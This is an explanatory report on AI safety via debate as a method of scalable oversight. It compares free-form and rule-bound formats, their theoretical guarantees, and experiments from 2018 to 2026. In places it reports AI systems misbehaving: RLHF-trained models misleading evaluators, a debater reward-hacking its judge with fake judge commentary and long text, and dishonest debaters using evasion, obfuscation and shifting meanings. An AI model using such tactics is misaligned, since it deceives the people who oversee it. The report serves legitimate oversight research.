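# Stock debate and rigidly structured debate in AI safety: what a fixed format guarantees and what it costs

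## What debate is for and what a format can fix

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor cannot answer or check alone. Two AI systems argue over an answer in front of a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, and training rewards the system the judge picks. Irving, Christiano and Amodei set out the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), and researchers have since built many versions, which differ chiefly in their format. Some let two debaters write whatever they like and have the judge read all of it. Others have strict rules about what each debater may say, which piece of the argument goes on to the next round, and how the last piece settles the debate. Most experiments have studied free argument, while nearly all theorems are about games with strict rules.

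### Rewarding answers that nobody can check

People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image or picking up a block with a robotic gripper, and a machine can learn these by imitation. Other tasks are too hard for a person to perform but easy to judge. Irving and colleagues give the example of making a robot do a backflip using awkward controls. Training is harder when a person can neither perform the task nor judge the answer, because the answer has a flaw too subtle to spot without help.

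Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common method for training language models. People compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to score well with the reward model. This process measures approval. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that approval can also reflect length, persuasiveness or agreement with the reader's own views.

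*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measures the damage by comparing how often human evaluators misjudged a model's answers before and after such training. Their error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% on question answering and from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming tasks. Human approval also rose, without a matching rise in correctness.

Replacing the human evaluator with a model doesn't help by itself. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with a smaller Gemini model assigning the reward. The reward rose while the share of correct answers fell. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of the solutions contained passages presented as commentary from the judge or another participant. Meanwhile, the judge's written checks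 shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

### The basic game

Debate adds an opponent with a reason to point out what is wrong. The simplest version has five steps.

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer, and the two answers may coincide.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
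5. One debater's gain is the other's loss (the game is zero-sum), so each tries to raise its own chance of winning.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and he would win if the debate stopped there. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows this single line of objection and reply, without comparing every destination, until one side has nothing left that would change the judge's mind. If Alice drops Alaska halfway and proposes Hawaii, she loses, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska.

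The hope behind debate is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues call this their central claim and treat it as an empirical question. If it holds, a debater training against a strong opponent does best by telling the truth, and after training people can take its first answer and skip the debate.

Evidence on the claim is mixed. In the mathematics experiment, Kenton and colleagues also ran a version in which the same model criticised each solution, and the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer than with one side only. Liu and colleagues had 369 people judge debates about detective stories and found that rhetorical devices such as jargon and padding moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. In half of the altered debates, that side was accusing an innocent suspect. The figure probably overstates the effect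 of ordinary rhetoric, because the experimenters kept only altered debates that had already swayed at least one language model. Still, training a debater against a judge similarly selects for whatever sways the judge.

To find out whether the second debater helps, experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues to the judge and may be assigned the wrong answer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the judge questions the adviser over a fixed number of rounds and then chooses. Forcing the adviser to defend an answer it wouldn't endorse can make consultancy look worse than it is, and debate better by comparison. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) therefore prefer open consultancy, where the adviser argues for the answer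 it produced itself.

Multi-agent "debate" is a different technique with almost the same name. Several models answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own, and choose a final answer by majority vote. The purpose is to get more accurate facts or better reasoning from the group. No judge decides between sides, so the method doesn't address how a weak supervisor could reward a stronger system.

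### Five things a format may fix or leave open

This report uses "stock debate" for what papers call free-form, free-text or unstructured debate. Two debaters exchange free text, a judge picks the winner from the whole transcript, and the rules cover only length and turn order. In rigidly structured debate, the rules fix the permitted moves, where the argument narrows, and how the verdict follows from the last step. Many formats fall between the two, because a designer can fix some of these things and leave others open.

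A format can fix which side each debater takes. Carro and colleagues assigned a true statement to one copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and a false statement to another. They also required each debater to keep to a consistent position, because models tuned to be truthful might otherwise drift into stating the same position in different words. Elasky and colleagues let the sides form freely. A proposer writes a solution, a critic agrees or disagrees, and both can win. A reward can also assign a side implicitly. Kenton and colleagues instructed their critic to confirm correct solutions but rewarded it only when the judge rejected a solution, and by late in training it rarely conceded anything.

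The order of turns matters. When debaters speak in sequence, the second has seen the first's argument, and there was earlier evidence that this tilts the judge towards the second speaker. Carro and colleagues therefore had their debaters write at the same time, seeing only earlier rounds. But taking turns is useful in the vacation example, where the passport objection is worth making only after Bob has said Bali.

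Formats also differ in the moves they permit. In stock debate, a debater may write anything that fits the length limit. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer arguments and won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's bias toward long text. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but left the critic too little room to explain a subtle error. A rigid format also constrains content. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice may only decompose her claim, which means splitting it into subclaims whose answers settle it, and say which subclaims are true. Bob may then either object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors or choose a subclaim to pursue.

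The judge ends up examining whatever point the debate narrows to. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes one AI system that submits a large change to a codebase and another that reviews it. The reviewer says that a certain function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The submitter traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step, a call to an outside library. The submitter cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version. Now the judge only has to look up a version number. Free-form debaters can choose to narrow like this, but they can also argue several points at once. A rigid format forces them to narrow through recursion, in which one subclaim or objection becomes the whole topic of the next round. The format must also specify who chooses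 that topic. Usually the opponent does, but in prover-estimator debate the debater who made the subclaims chooses among them after seeing what probabilities the opponent gives them.

Finally, a stock judge reaches a verdict by weighing everything and forming an impression. In the game of Li and colleagues, the judge answers only one question, about the last surviving subclaim, and Alice wins the whole debate if her answer matches the judge's. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count the bits of the transcript that a verifier must inspect. They prove that for every problem that debate can efficiently decide, this count grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, so doubling the size adds a constant number of bits. These are bits of a formal transcript, so the result does not estimate how much time a human judge would need.

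### What a guarantee says

A guarantee is a statement that honest play wins under certain assumptions. A debater plays honestly by defending the correct answer and making only claims it believes are true. The assumptions may concern how much the debaters can compute, which problems they argue about, or what the judge gets right. The 2018 paper already gave such a guarantee for every problem in the class PSPACE (roughly, whatever a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes).

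A guarantee for a debate format has two parts, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that a debater defending a correct claim can win whatever the opponent does. For example, a tenant who has paid the rent every month can prove it with bank statements, whatever the landlord alleges. Soundness means that a debater defending a false claim loses with at least a stated probability. For example, if a charity claims to have delivered 1,000 parcels but delivered only 750, a call to a randomly chosen supposed recipient has a 1/4 chance of exposing the false claim, and ten such calls have about a 94% chance. Either part is worthless alone, because a judge who accepts every claim gives perfect completeness and one who rejects every claim gives perfect soundness.

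Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, express this with two probabilities, c and s, where 1 ≥ c > 1/2 > s ≥ 0. If the claim is true, a debater who defends it honestly gets the verdict "true" with probability at least c, whatever the opponent does. If the claim is false, an honest opponent keeps the probability of that verdict to at most s, whatever the other debater does. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap between c and s.

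Both definitions leave open what kind of strategy the honest debater needs. The better case is a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the opponent does. Wearing a seat belt is an example, because it is the best choice however other people drive. The weaker case is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy first and the other responds to it. When one child cuts a cake and another picks a slice, the cutter does best by cutting evenly, but the picker can't rely on a fixed rule like "take the left slice" because the best choice depends on the cut.

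The difference matters in debate because, under a Stackelberg guarantee, every dishonest strategy has a winning reply, but that reply may be complicated and different each time. Li and colleagues argue that dominant strategies are much more stable and tractable training targets. That seems plausible, though they support it with theory rather than a training run.

Theorists also need a mathematical stand-in for the judge, so they use a human-judgement oracle, a black box that answers single small questions and that the players can only query. For example, a decorator can phone the owner of a house to ask whether a shade suits the hall and get a yes or a no, but no number of calls gives the decorator a copy of the owner's taste. In the 2023 paper, the oracle also covers other outside feedback, such as search results or sensor readings. Both the debaters and the judge may consult the oracle,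 but in practice the debaters do this by predicting from their own knowledge what a person would say. Only the judge's queries take up a person's time, so theorists count those carefully in their theorems.

Computer science has methods that let a weak checker verify the work of a far more powerful prover, but they need an exact definition of what counts as correct, and nobody has one for human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the main theorems behind these methods become false once the computation may query a black box, such as an oracle standing in for human judgement, and that making two provers compete restores efficient checking. The oracle is also an idealisation, because its answers to the smallest questions are correct by definition. Jargon therefore cannot mislead it in the way it misled people judging detective stories.

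### Why a guarantee needs rules

A guarantee that holds "whatever the opponent does" must specify what the opponent can do. In the prover-estimator paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a debate protocol as two sets of permitted strategies and a verifier, a procedure that turns the exchange of messages into a payoff for each side. A theorem about the protocol can cover only the strategies in those sets.

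Stock debate technically fits the definition, since "any text of up to 100 words" is a well-defined set of moves and the verifier can be made of prompts and a language model. But nobody can state how a person turns several hundred words of free argument into a verdict, so nobody can prove which argument wins. A rigid format avoids this problem by having the judge answer only one small question at the end of a fixed chain of moves. The proof then has to assume only that the judge answers that question correctly, and the rules determine what the answer implies about the original claim.

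This doesn't show that an honest debater can win with reasonable effort. A dishonest debater may build an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument containing a flaw that neither side can locate with reasonable effort. A winning reply then exists, but the honest debater can't find it. A guarantee also doesn't show that training will lead to honest play. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that earlier theory analysed the game for a known judge, whereas debaters in training have to work out from the verdicts what the judge accepts. The paper constructs cases in which opposing debaters never learn the right answers, while two cooperating debaters learn them after a constant number of mistakes.

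## The 2018 debate game and the proof behind it

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed a game close to stock debate, in which a person judges under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Their guarantee applies to a much stricter game, in which a simple algorithm replaces the person.

The proposal has the human judge treat refuting a single point as enough to win, even if the opponent has made several others. Competitive debaters would find this convention strange, but Irving and colleagues need it because a short debate follows only one line through all the possible arguments. They compare debate to the board game Go. Whether an opening move is good depends on every possible continuation, and there are far too many to examine. But one game between two very strong players is good evidence about the move, and a novice can count the score at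 the end.

The convention works poorly when a conclusion rests on many weak pieces of evidence. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters then state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent gains by attacking a weak point only if the debater overstated it. Both the convention and this change depend on the judge following them. A person who learns that one of Bob's points was misleading may still side with him because another was moving.

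### P, NP and PSPACE

The guarantee comes from computational complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them as the input grows. A problem here is a family of yes-or-no questions, such as "do the roads on this map connect town A to town B?", with one question for each possible map.

The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. The road-map question is in P. Theorists use polynomial time as a rough stand-in for "feasible", because exponential growth such as 2ⁿ soon requires more steps than any computer can perform.

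NP contains the yes-or-no problems where a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" answer in polynomial time, even if finding that evidence takes far longer. Suppose a university wants to know whether its exams fit into ten time slots without any student having two at once. Nobody knows a fast general method for finding such a timetable, but checking a finished one is quick.

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns. A computer can go through the possible games one at a time, reusing the same memory. Nobody knows how to write down short, checkable evidence for the answer, since a winning strategy needs a reply to everything the opponent might do. PSPACE includes all of NP, which includes all of P. Most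 researchers believe the three classes differ, though nobody has proved it.

Irving and colleagues model the judge as a polynomial-time algorithm, H, and ask which questions a model can be trained to answer under different kinds of supervision. If the model learns to imitate H's answers, the limit is P. If the model proposes answers with evidence and H checks them, the limit is NP. If two debaters alternate for a number of turns that may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the limit is PSPACE.

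### A formula played as a game

Alice and Bob debate the statement "for every x there is a y different from x", where x and y can each be 0 or 1. Logicians write it as ∀x ∃y (x ≠ y). Alice says it is true and Bob says it is false.

1. Bob picks x, because the statement claims to hold for every x and he wants a counterexample.
2. Alice sees his choice and picks y.
3. The judge checks whether the two digits differ. If they do, Alice wins.

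If Bob picks 0, Alice picks 1, and if he picks 1, she picks 0. She wins either way, and the statement is true.

Reversing the order gives "there is a y that differs from every x", or ∃y ∀x (x ≠ y). This statement is false, and Alice loses the game because she has to pick first and Bob can copy her digit. The judge does the same check in both games, so the different result comes entirely from the order of the moves.

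The same thing works for longer formulas, as working backward from the last choice shows. If Alice makes that choice, she can win whenever at least one value makes the rest of the formula true, which is what "there is" means. If Bob makes it, she is sure to win only when every value does, which is what "for every" means. The same reasoning applies to each earlier choice, so whoever is right at the start always has a move that keeps them right. A formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ combinations of values, but the debaters produce only one of them, and the judge evaluates the formula once.

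This proves the theorem for quantified formulas. To cover the rest of PSPACE, Irving and colleagues cite a textbook result that any PSPACE problem can be efficiently rewritten as such a formula. Brown-Cohen and colleagues sketch the reason. Suppose a computer has 1,000 bits of memory. It can be in at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, so if it finishes, it does so within that many steps. Alice claims that it ends on "yes" and writes down the contents of its memory halfway through the run. Bob says which half he disputes, and Alice writes down the memory contents at the midpoint of that half. After at most 1,000 rounds, they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

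Debate with such a judge can't go beyond PSPACE either, because a computer could work through all possible debates one at a time and find out who wins with best play. Li and colleagues trace the underlying idea to 1981 work on alternating Turing machines, a model of computation with the same two kinds of choice. OpenAI's later cross-examination rule extends debate to a larger class, NEXP.

Irving and colleagues also apply the halving trick to counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes up to 16, when there are only six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). At each step she must split her count into two counts that add up to it.

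1. Alice says four primes lie between 1 and 8 and three between 9 and 16. Bob disputes the second count.
2. She says one lies between 9 and 12 and two between 13 and 16. Bob again disputes the second.
3. She says one lies between 13 and 14 and one between 15 and 16. Bob disputes the second.
4. She says that 15 is prime and 16 isn't. Bob disputes 15.
5. The judge divides 15 by 3, and Alice loses.

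However Alice split her false total, at least one half would have been false. The debate takes n splits for numbers up to 2ⁿ. The judge only has to add the halves at each split and test one number at the end.

### What the proof assumes

Bob has to know which half is false. That is easy for numbers up to 16, but the fastest counting method Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2ⁿᐟ² steps for n-bit numbers, or about 10³⁰ steps when n is 200. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computation. Li and colleagues note that obfuscated arguments can make the guarantee fail when the debaters have equal but limited computing power.

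The judge may be slow and ignorant but must never make a mistake. In the prime debate the outcome depends on one check, so a judge who believes that 15 is prime gives Alice the win, and the earlier steps can't correct the error. Irving and colleagues worry in particular about belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion sounds right. Bob's refutation may rest on a premise that both debaters accept and the judge doesn't. Among other remedies, Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote of several judges. Voting should help against mistakes that differ from judge to judge, but much less against a prejudice that most of them share.

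The proof also needs a precisely defined game. Under the theorem, a designer starts with a problem and can then choose a judge to suit it. A human judge is fixed before the problem is chosen, and nobody knows which problems that person's way of judging suits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that debaters in the formal model may write any string of symbols, and that the judge's algorithm alone gives the strings their meaning. Replacing the algorithm with a person therefore removes the rules that made the proof work, even if the debaters still take turns and keep to a length limit.

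Irving and colleagues write, "These complexity class arguments are analogies only". The theorem shows that a weak judge can in principle supervise much stronger systems, which gives some reason to hope the natural-language game will work, but its guarantee doesn't apply to that game.

Even in the formal setting, the halving trick fails for simulations with random steps, though it works when each step determines the next. Suppose Alice reports a simulated run of 1,000 coin tosses that all came up heads. Each toss is plausible, so Bob can't point to a wrong step. Here he could point to the total number of heads instead, but Irving and colleagues don't believe that every false simulation has a statistic that exposes it. Fixing the random numbers in advance restores the theorem, but they doubt that real systems could learn to play the resulting game.

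Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, objects that the 2018 paper mentions a zero-sum game without formalising or analysing it. This criticism seems too harsh for the version with the algorithm H, but it is fair for the version with a human judge, whose verdicts nobody has specified. In Sornwanee's own model, debaters who know the truth choose in turn which of two possible answers to defend, then present evidence to a person who adds it up. Each debater on the winning side has an equal chance of the reward.

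Suppose that true answers are slightly easier to support, but each debater slightly prefers the person to be wrong. Two debaters both tell the truth, because the second could beat a lie by the first and take the whole reward. Three debaters all lie, because a majority outweighs the small advantage of the truth. If true answers are slightly harder to support and debaters slightly prefer the person to be right, the results reverse: two debaters lie and three tell the truth. With two debaters, the answer that is easier to support wins in both cases. The 2018 hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie is an assumption of this model.

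### Handwritten digits, 2018

Language models were too weak for useful free-text debate in 2018, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judge was a small neural network that saw only four or six pixels of each image. The researchers trained this judge beforehand on random pixels from the bright strokes of the digits.

Both debaters saw the whole image. One had to argue for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. After naming their digits, they took turns revealing one bright pixel each, and they could not lie about a pixel's position or value. The judge compared how strongly the revealed pixels supported the two digits. In a second version, the debater arguing against the correct digit did not have to name a digit and won if the judge chose any wrong one.

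| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Debate, liar not committed | Debate, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

With four pixels, debate without commitment added 11.5 percentage points, and requiring the liar to commit to a digit added another 25.5. The committed liar had to choose a digit that fit every pixel its opponent might reveal. It still had an advantage, since the experimenters tried all nine wrong digits for each image and counted a win for the liar if any succeeded.

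The rule that debaters could reveal only bright pixels also hurt the honest debater. Successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues think this rule is probably the reason. Without it, an honest debater could have ruled out an 8 by showing a dark pixel where an 8 has a stroke.

The figures are now mainly of historical interest. The debaters were search programs rather than trained systems, and they tried 10,000 continuations per move and could consult the judge freely. The experiment also had no consultancy condition, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the presence of an opponent and how much from having someone informed choose half the pixels. By 2026 Kenton and colleagues were training language models as debaters.

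Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could debate whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. The debaters could write freely and draw rectangles, and each could reveal one pixel. In one imagined debate, Alice says that a small rectangle is centred on the cat's green eye. Bob answers that it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and they continue until they disagree about a pixel she can reveal. Irving and colleagues report that lying was extremely difficult once people knew how to play, but they base this on informal games and give no figures.

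### When truth wins in a model of debate

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, modelled the exchange of arguments directly. In their general framework, two debaters see the state of the world and a question, choose answers simultaneously, and then argue in turn before a judge. The error of a debate is the distance between the winning answer and the truth. They ask under what conditions optimal play by the debaters brings this error to zero.

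To get definite results, they study a simple case called feature debate, which the MNIST experiment inspired. A long list of features describes the world, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the correct answer depends on some of them. In each round, each debater makes one argument, which reveals the true value of one feature. After N rounds, the judge forms an estimate by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on evidence, but doesn't account for the debaters having selected the evidence. Each debater gains by having an answer closer to that estimate than the opponent's.

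Truth wins whenever the answer depends on at most N features, because either debater can then reveal all of them without the other's help, and the opponent cannot hide them again.

Debate can also fail when the answer depends on more facts than the honest debater has turns to reveal. Suppose a lamp is wired to four switches so that it is on when an odd number of them are up, and two debaters have three rounds to argue about whether it is on. The judge can't see the lamp and thinks each switch is equally likely to be up or down. The honest debater reveals three switches, and the opponent spends three turns on irrelevant facts. The judge is still at 50%, because the answer depends on the fourth switch. Both debaters can see that the lamp is on, but the best answer for each of them is "50%". The error is 1/2 however the switches are set. For other questions, it can reach 1, the worst possible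 value, in particular states of the world.

A dishonest debater can also waste the honest one's turns. Kovařík and Carey construct questions in which one feature reveals an unlikely problem and another reveals an equally unlikely fix. Each time the dishonest debater mentions a problem, the honest one has to use a turn to point out the fix, and the debate may end before the judge sees the relevant evidence.

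In their model, if swapping the order of speakers changes the payoffs a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. The MNIST results fit this. With four pixels and no commitment, the honest debater won 51.0% of the time when it moved first and 68.4% when it moved second. With commitment, the figures were 83.8% and 86.7%.

A judge can do better by announcing in advance a rule for choosing the winner. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, imagine a politician who asks two economists for four historical examples each. One side of the question has 32 supporting examples and the other only 8, but both can supply four, so the politician learns nothing from receiving them. Suppose the politician first publishes a random ranking of all possible sets of four examples and promises to side with whoever submits the higher-ranked set. The side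 with 32 examples can form 35,960 sets and the other only 70, so the weaker side wins about 0.2% of the time. The rule works only if having more examples means being right and the politician can verify each example. Finding a perfect rule can also be very hard, since even deciding whether one exists is NP-complete.

Debaters in feature debate can only reveal single facts, so they can't make the broader claims that the PSPACE proof depends on. Kovařík and Carey consider such claims, which an opponent can hold a debater to, critical to the success of debate. With them, the lamp question is easy to settle. Alice says that an odd number of the two left switches are up and an even number of the two right ones. Bob has to dispute one of these claims, Alice then states the position of each switch in that pair, Bob disputes one, and the judge looks at it. This works because arithmetic determines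 how claims about the parts settle the claim about the whole. For a debate in ordinary language, a designer would have to write rules for what each new claim commits a debater to, and Kovařík and Carey leave those rules to future work.

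## From free text to rules in OpenAI's human debates, 2019–2020

The 2018 theorem applies to a game judged by an algorithm, so it doesn't cover people arguing in ordinary language. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI began testing debate with people as debaters and judges. In *Writeup* (2020), Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe how they started with stock debate, found that dishonest debaters could get away with too much, and added rules, most of which exposed another problem.

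Human experts stood in for advanced AI systems, and laypeople for their supervisors. Barnes and colleagues compare this setup to hiring a physicist and paying according to how good the answers look to someone who knows no physics, which rewards careless and wrong answers. Rules that reward human experts for honesty might also work for training AI systems. If nobody can find such rules for people, training AI systems to be honest on similar questions will probably be difficult.

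The team settled on puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*, which need careful understanding but little mathematics. In one puzzle, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts, and the question is what happens to the water level. The level stays the same, because floating ice pushes aside its own weight in water and melts into that much water, while the bubble weighs almost nothing. One debater defended the correct answer and stayed honest throughout, while the other defended a clearly worse answer.

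Each question the OpenAI team chose had to have one right answer that the debaters understood and that attentive judges often missed. The team dropped a puzzle about slinkies because videos showed what happens but nobody could find a convincing explanation. The experiments therefore cover knowledge that someone can lay out as an argument, but not things an expert knows only from observation.

### Free text and evasion

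At first, debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, or about 60 words. The judges were workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The team planned to compare the judges' accuracy after a debate with two baselines: their accuracy before reading anything, and their accuracy after reading a single explanation of either the correct or an incorrect answer, a setup that resembles consultancy.

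Mechanical Turk workers tended to rush, so the team switched to more capable judges who could also interact with the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on one.

The team then gave up the statistical comparison and set a target of more than 90% correct verdicts, giving the judge at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. They wanted honesty to have a clear and systematic advantage, and they could check a fixed target faster than a difference between groups. But without baselines, nobody can tell how much the debate contributes to a correct verdict.

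Free text failed mainly because dishonest debaters could avoid the point. In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied from place to place. The opponent avoided answering by pretending not to understand what "varying" meant and asking a different question. Judges found it hard to keep track of which questions the debaters had answered. Many debates turned into two people repeating their most convincing argument in slightly different words.

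Dishonest debaters also gained by deciding how to approach the problem. They would break it down in a misleading way and then make claims that were each true. If the honest debater spent the debate attacking this argument instead of making their own, the judge tended to see the problem in the dishonest debater's terms.

More careful judges wouldn't solve this. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes imagines a perfectly careful judge who knows no physics. When two physicists each say the other has made a mistake, the judge can't tell which alleged mistake to examine. The debaters can tell, so the rules have to make use of their knowledge.

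### Recursion and ambiguity

The team responded by making the debates recursive. Each debater breaks the argument into a few explicit claims, and the next round is about a claim that the other side disputes, so neither debater can change the subject. The judge decides the debate based on the last round, which should concern something very narrow.

They also made the rounds symmetrical. Both debaters write at the same time, and each builds a case and attacks the other's. They did this to stop one side from controlling how the judge sees the problem, and to remove any advantage from speaking first or last.

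Recursion made ambiguity a much bigger problem. Taking a small piece out of an argument removes much of the context that gave its words meaning, and a debater limited to 250 characters can't define every term again. A dishonest debater can then claim to have meant whatever is easiest to defend in the current round.

One physics debate was about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the edge. Displacement is the volume of water an object pushes aside, but "the iceberg" can refer to two things.

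- If it means the ice alone, its displacement does increase, because more of the ice is now under water. But water has filled the space that the air used to occupy, so the level in the tub doesn't change and nothing spills.
- If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would make the water spill. But the total displacement doesn't increase, because the weight has hardly changed.

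No single meaning makes both steps of the argument true. The opponent talks about the ice alone when the honest debater disputes that the displacement increases, but includes the air when the honest debater disputes that water spills over. A judge who sees only one of these exchanges finds the defence reasonable. This tactic is known as the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

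The honest debater can ask which meaning the opponent intends. That works when there are two meanings and room for a reply, but Barnes and colleagues list several more for this phrase. It could refer to the volume of ice below the waterline, the water displaced by the iceberg's weight, or even displaced air. With less familiar concepts, the debater may not have enough space to clear up every ambiguity. The judge can't rule against everyone who is ambiguous either, because the 250-character limit can make honest debaters ambiguous too.

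### Cross-examination

Barnes first considered making debaters write down in advance every claim they might use. This proved impractical because an opponent can question an argument in too many ways to prepare for. She told Filan that Christiano passed on the solution from Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory.

In cross-examination, the system saves a copy of a debater each time the debater makes a statement. The opponent can later question that copy, which has not seen the rest of the debate. In effect, a statement means whatever the debater would have said it meant right after making it.

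In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks the saved copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air. The copy doesn't know which step of the argument is under attack, so it can't choose the convenient answer. If it says "only the ice", the honest debater disputes the claim that water must spill over. If it says "the ice and the air", the honest debater disputes the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, since the air escapes rather than sinking. If the copy answers at random, the honest debater can ask several times and show the judge two conflicting answers.

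The copy may also refuse to answer or object to the wording. The honest debater can then rephrase the question and, if the copy is still evasive, quote its replies as evidence. Barnes and colleagues only hope that this will work, and they think a dishonest debater may be able to defeat the rule by combining evasion with inconsistency. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it uses the judge's time only when a debater quotes an answer.

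Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the team had to approximate the rule. In one version, a debater who got an unexpected answer could return to the round where the disputed statement first appeared. The opponent then specified what it meant, and the two replayed the debate from there. This relies on the debaters' good faith, because a losing debater could keep sending the debate back.

In another version, each debater has a teammate outside the room. When a debater suspects that an opponent's answer has shifted to suit the argument, the opponent's teammate reads the debate only up to the original statement and answers the same question. The accuser's teammate then tries to tell which answer came from the opponent and which from the opponent's teammate, and a correct guess wins the debate. Barnes and colleagues hadn't tested this version when they described it. A reader pointed out that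 a blind guess is right half the time, so a team with less than a 50% chance of convincing the judge should always make the accusation.

AI systems can be copied, but training them under this rule might be unstable. A dishonest debater does best if its answers match those of its own copies but its opponent, also a copy of the same model, can't predict them. Barnes and colleagues compare this to two teams of two playing rock-paper-scissors. All four players think alike, teammates lose if they make different moves, and they can't coordinate in secret. If teammates always play rock, the other team can predict it, but if they each choose at random, they often fail to match. The researchers suspect that no pair of strategies in this game is stable.

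### The rules in early 2020

The version that Barnes and colleagues considered most promising in *Writeup* combines these ideas. One debater starts by defending a claim and the other by defending an objection to it.

1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time. It consists of two to four supporting claims and must fit within 250 characters, including the claim or objection it supports.
2. Both then write objections to the other's argument, again within 250 characters. They may object to a single claim or to the way the claims fit together.
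3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection to their own argument. A conceded objection becomes part of that argument. By challenging one, a debater accepts that the whole debate may turn on it.
4. One challenged objection becomes the topic of the next round. The number of rounds has a fixed limit.
5. When no challenged objection is left or the debate reaches the limit, the judge decides whether the last claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection or without it. Whoever wins this round wins the debate.

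A debater may cross-examine instead of making an argument. The question and the answer can each be up to 200 characters long. The debater can ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. The team hadn't settled who should choose the objection in step 4, so they let the dishonest debater choose as a precaution.

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the game with prime numbers. The dishonest debater claims there are nine primes up to 20, and the honest debater objects that there are eight (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19).

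In support, the dishonest debater says that there are five primes up to 10. That leaves four between 11 and 20, which is correct, so the mistake must be in the first count. The honest debater objects that there are only four primes in that range, and this becomes the topic of the next round.

The dishonest debater now says that two primes lie "between 5 and 10", which leaves three up to 5. The count of three is correct, but "between 5 and 10" is ambiguous. If it includes 5, there are two such primes, 5 and 7, but the debater has counted 5 twice, so the parts don't add up to five primes. If it excludes 5, the parts add up, but the claim of two primes is false because 7 is the only prime in the range.

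Before objecting, the honest debater asks the saved copy to define the phrase in mathematical symbols. The copy answers that the phrase means greater than 5 and at most 10. The honest debater then objects that this range contains only one prime, which the judge can check by going through the five numbers from 6 to 10. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would instead have objected to how the claims fit together.

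Judges in this game are told to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest, so they treat anything both sides accept as true and rule against anyone they catch in a clear lie. They don't have to weigh two large arguments against each other. Barnes and colleagues argue that the assumption needn't always hold. If judges prefer an honest debater to every kind of dishonest one more than half the time, honesty is the best strategy, however they judge a debate between two liars. Training is harder, because early on both debaters may be partly dishonest, and a judge who rewards only complete honesty gives them no reason to become a little more honest.

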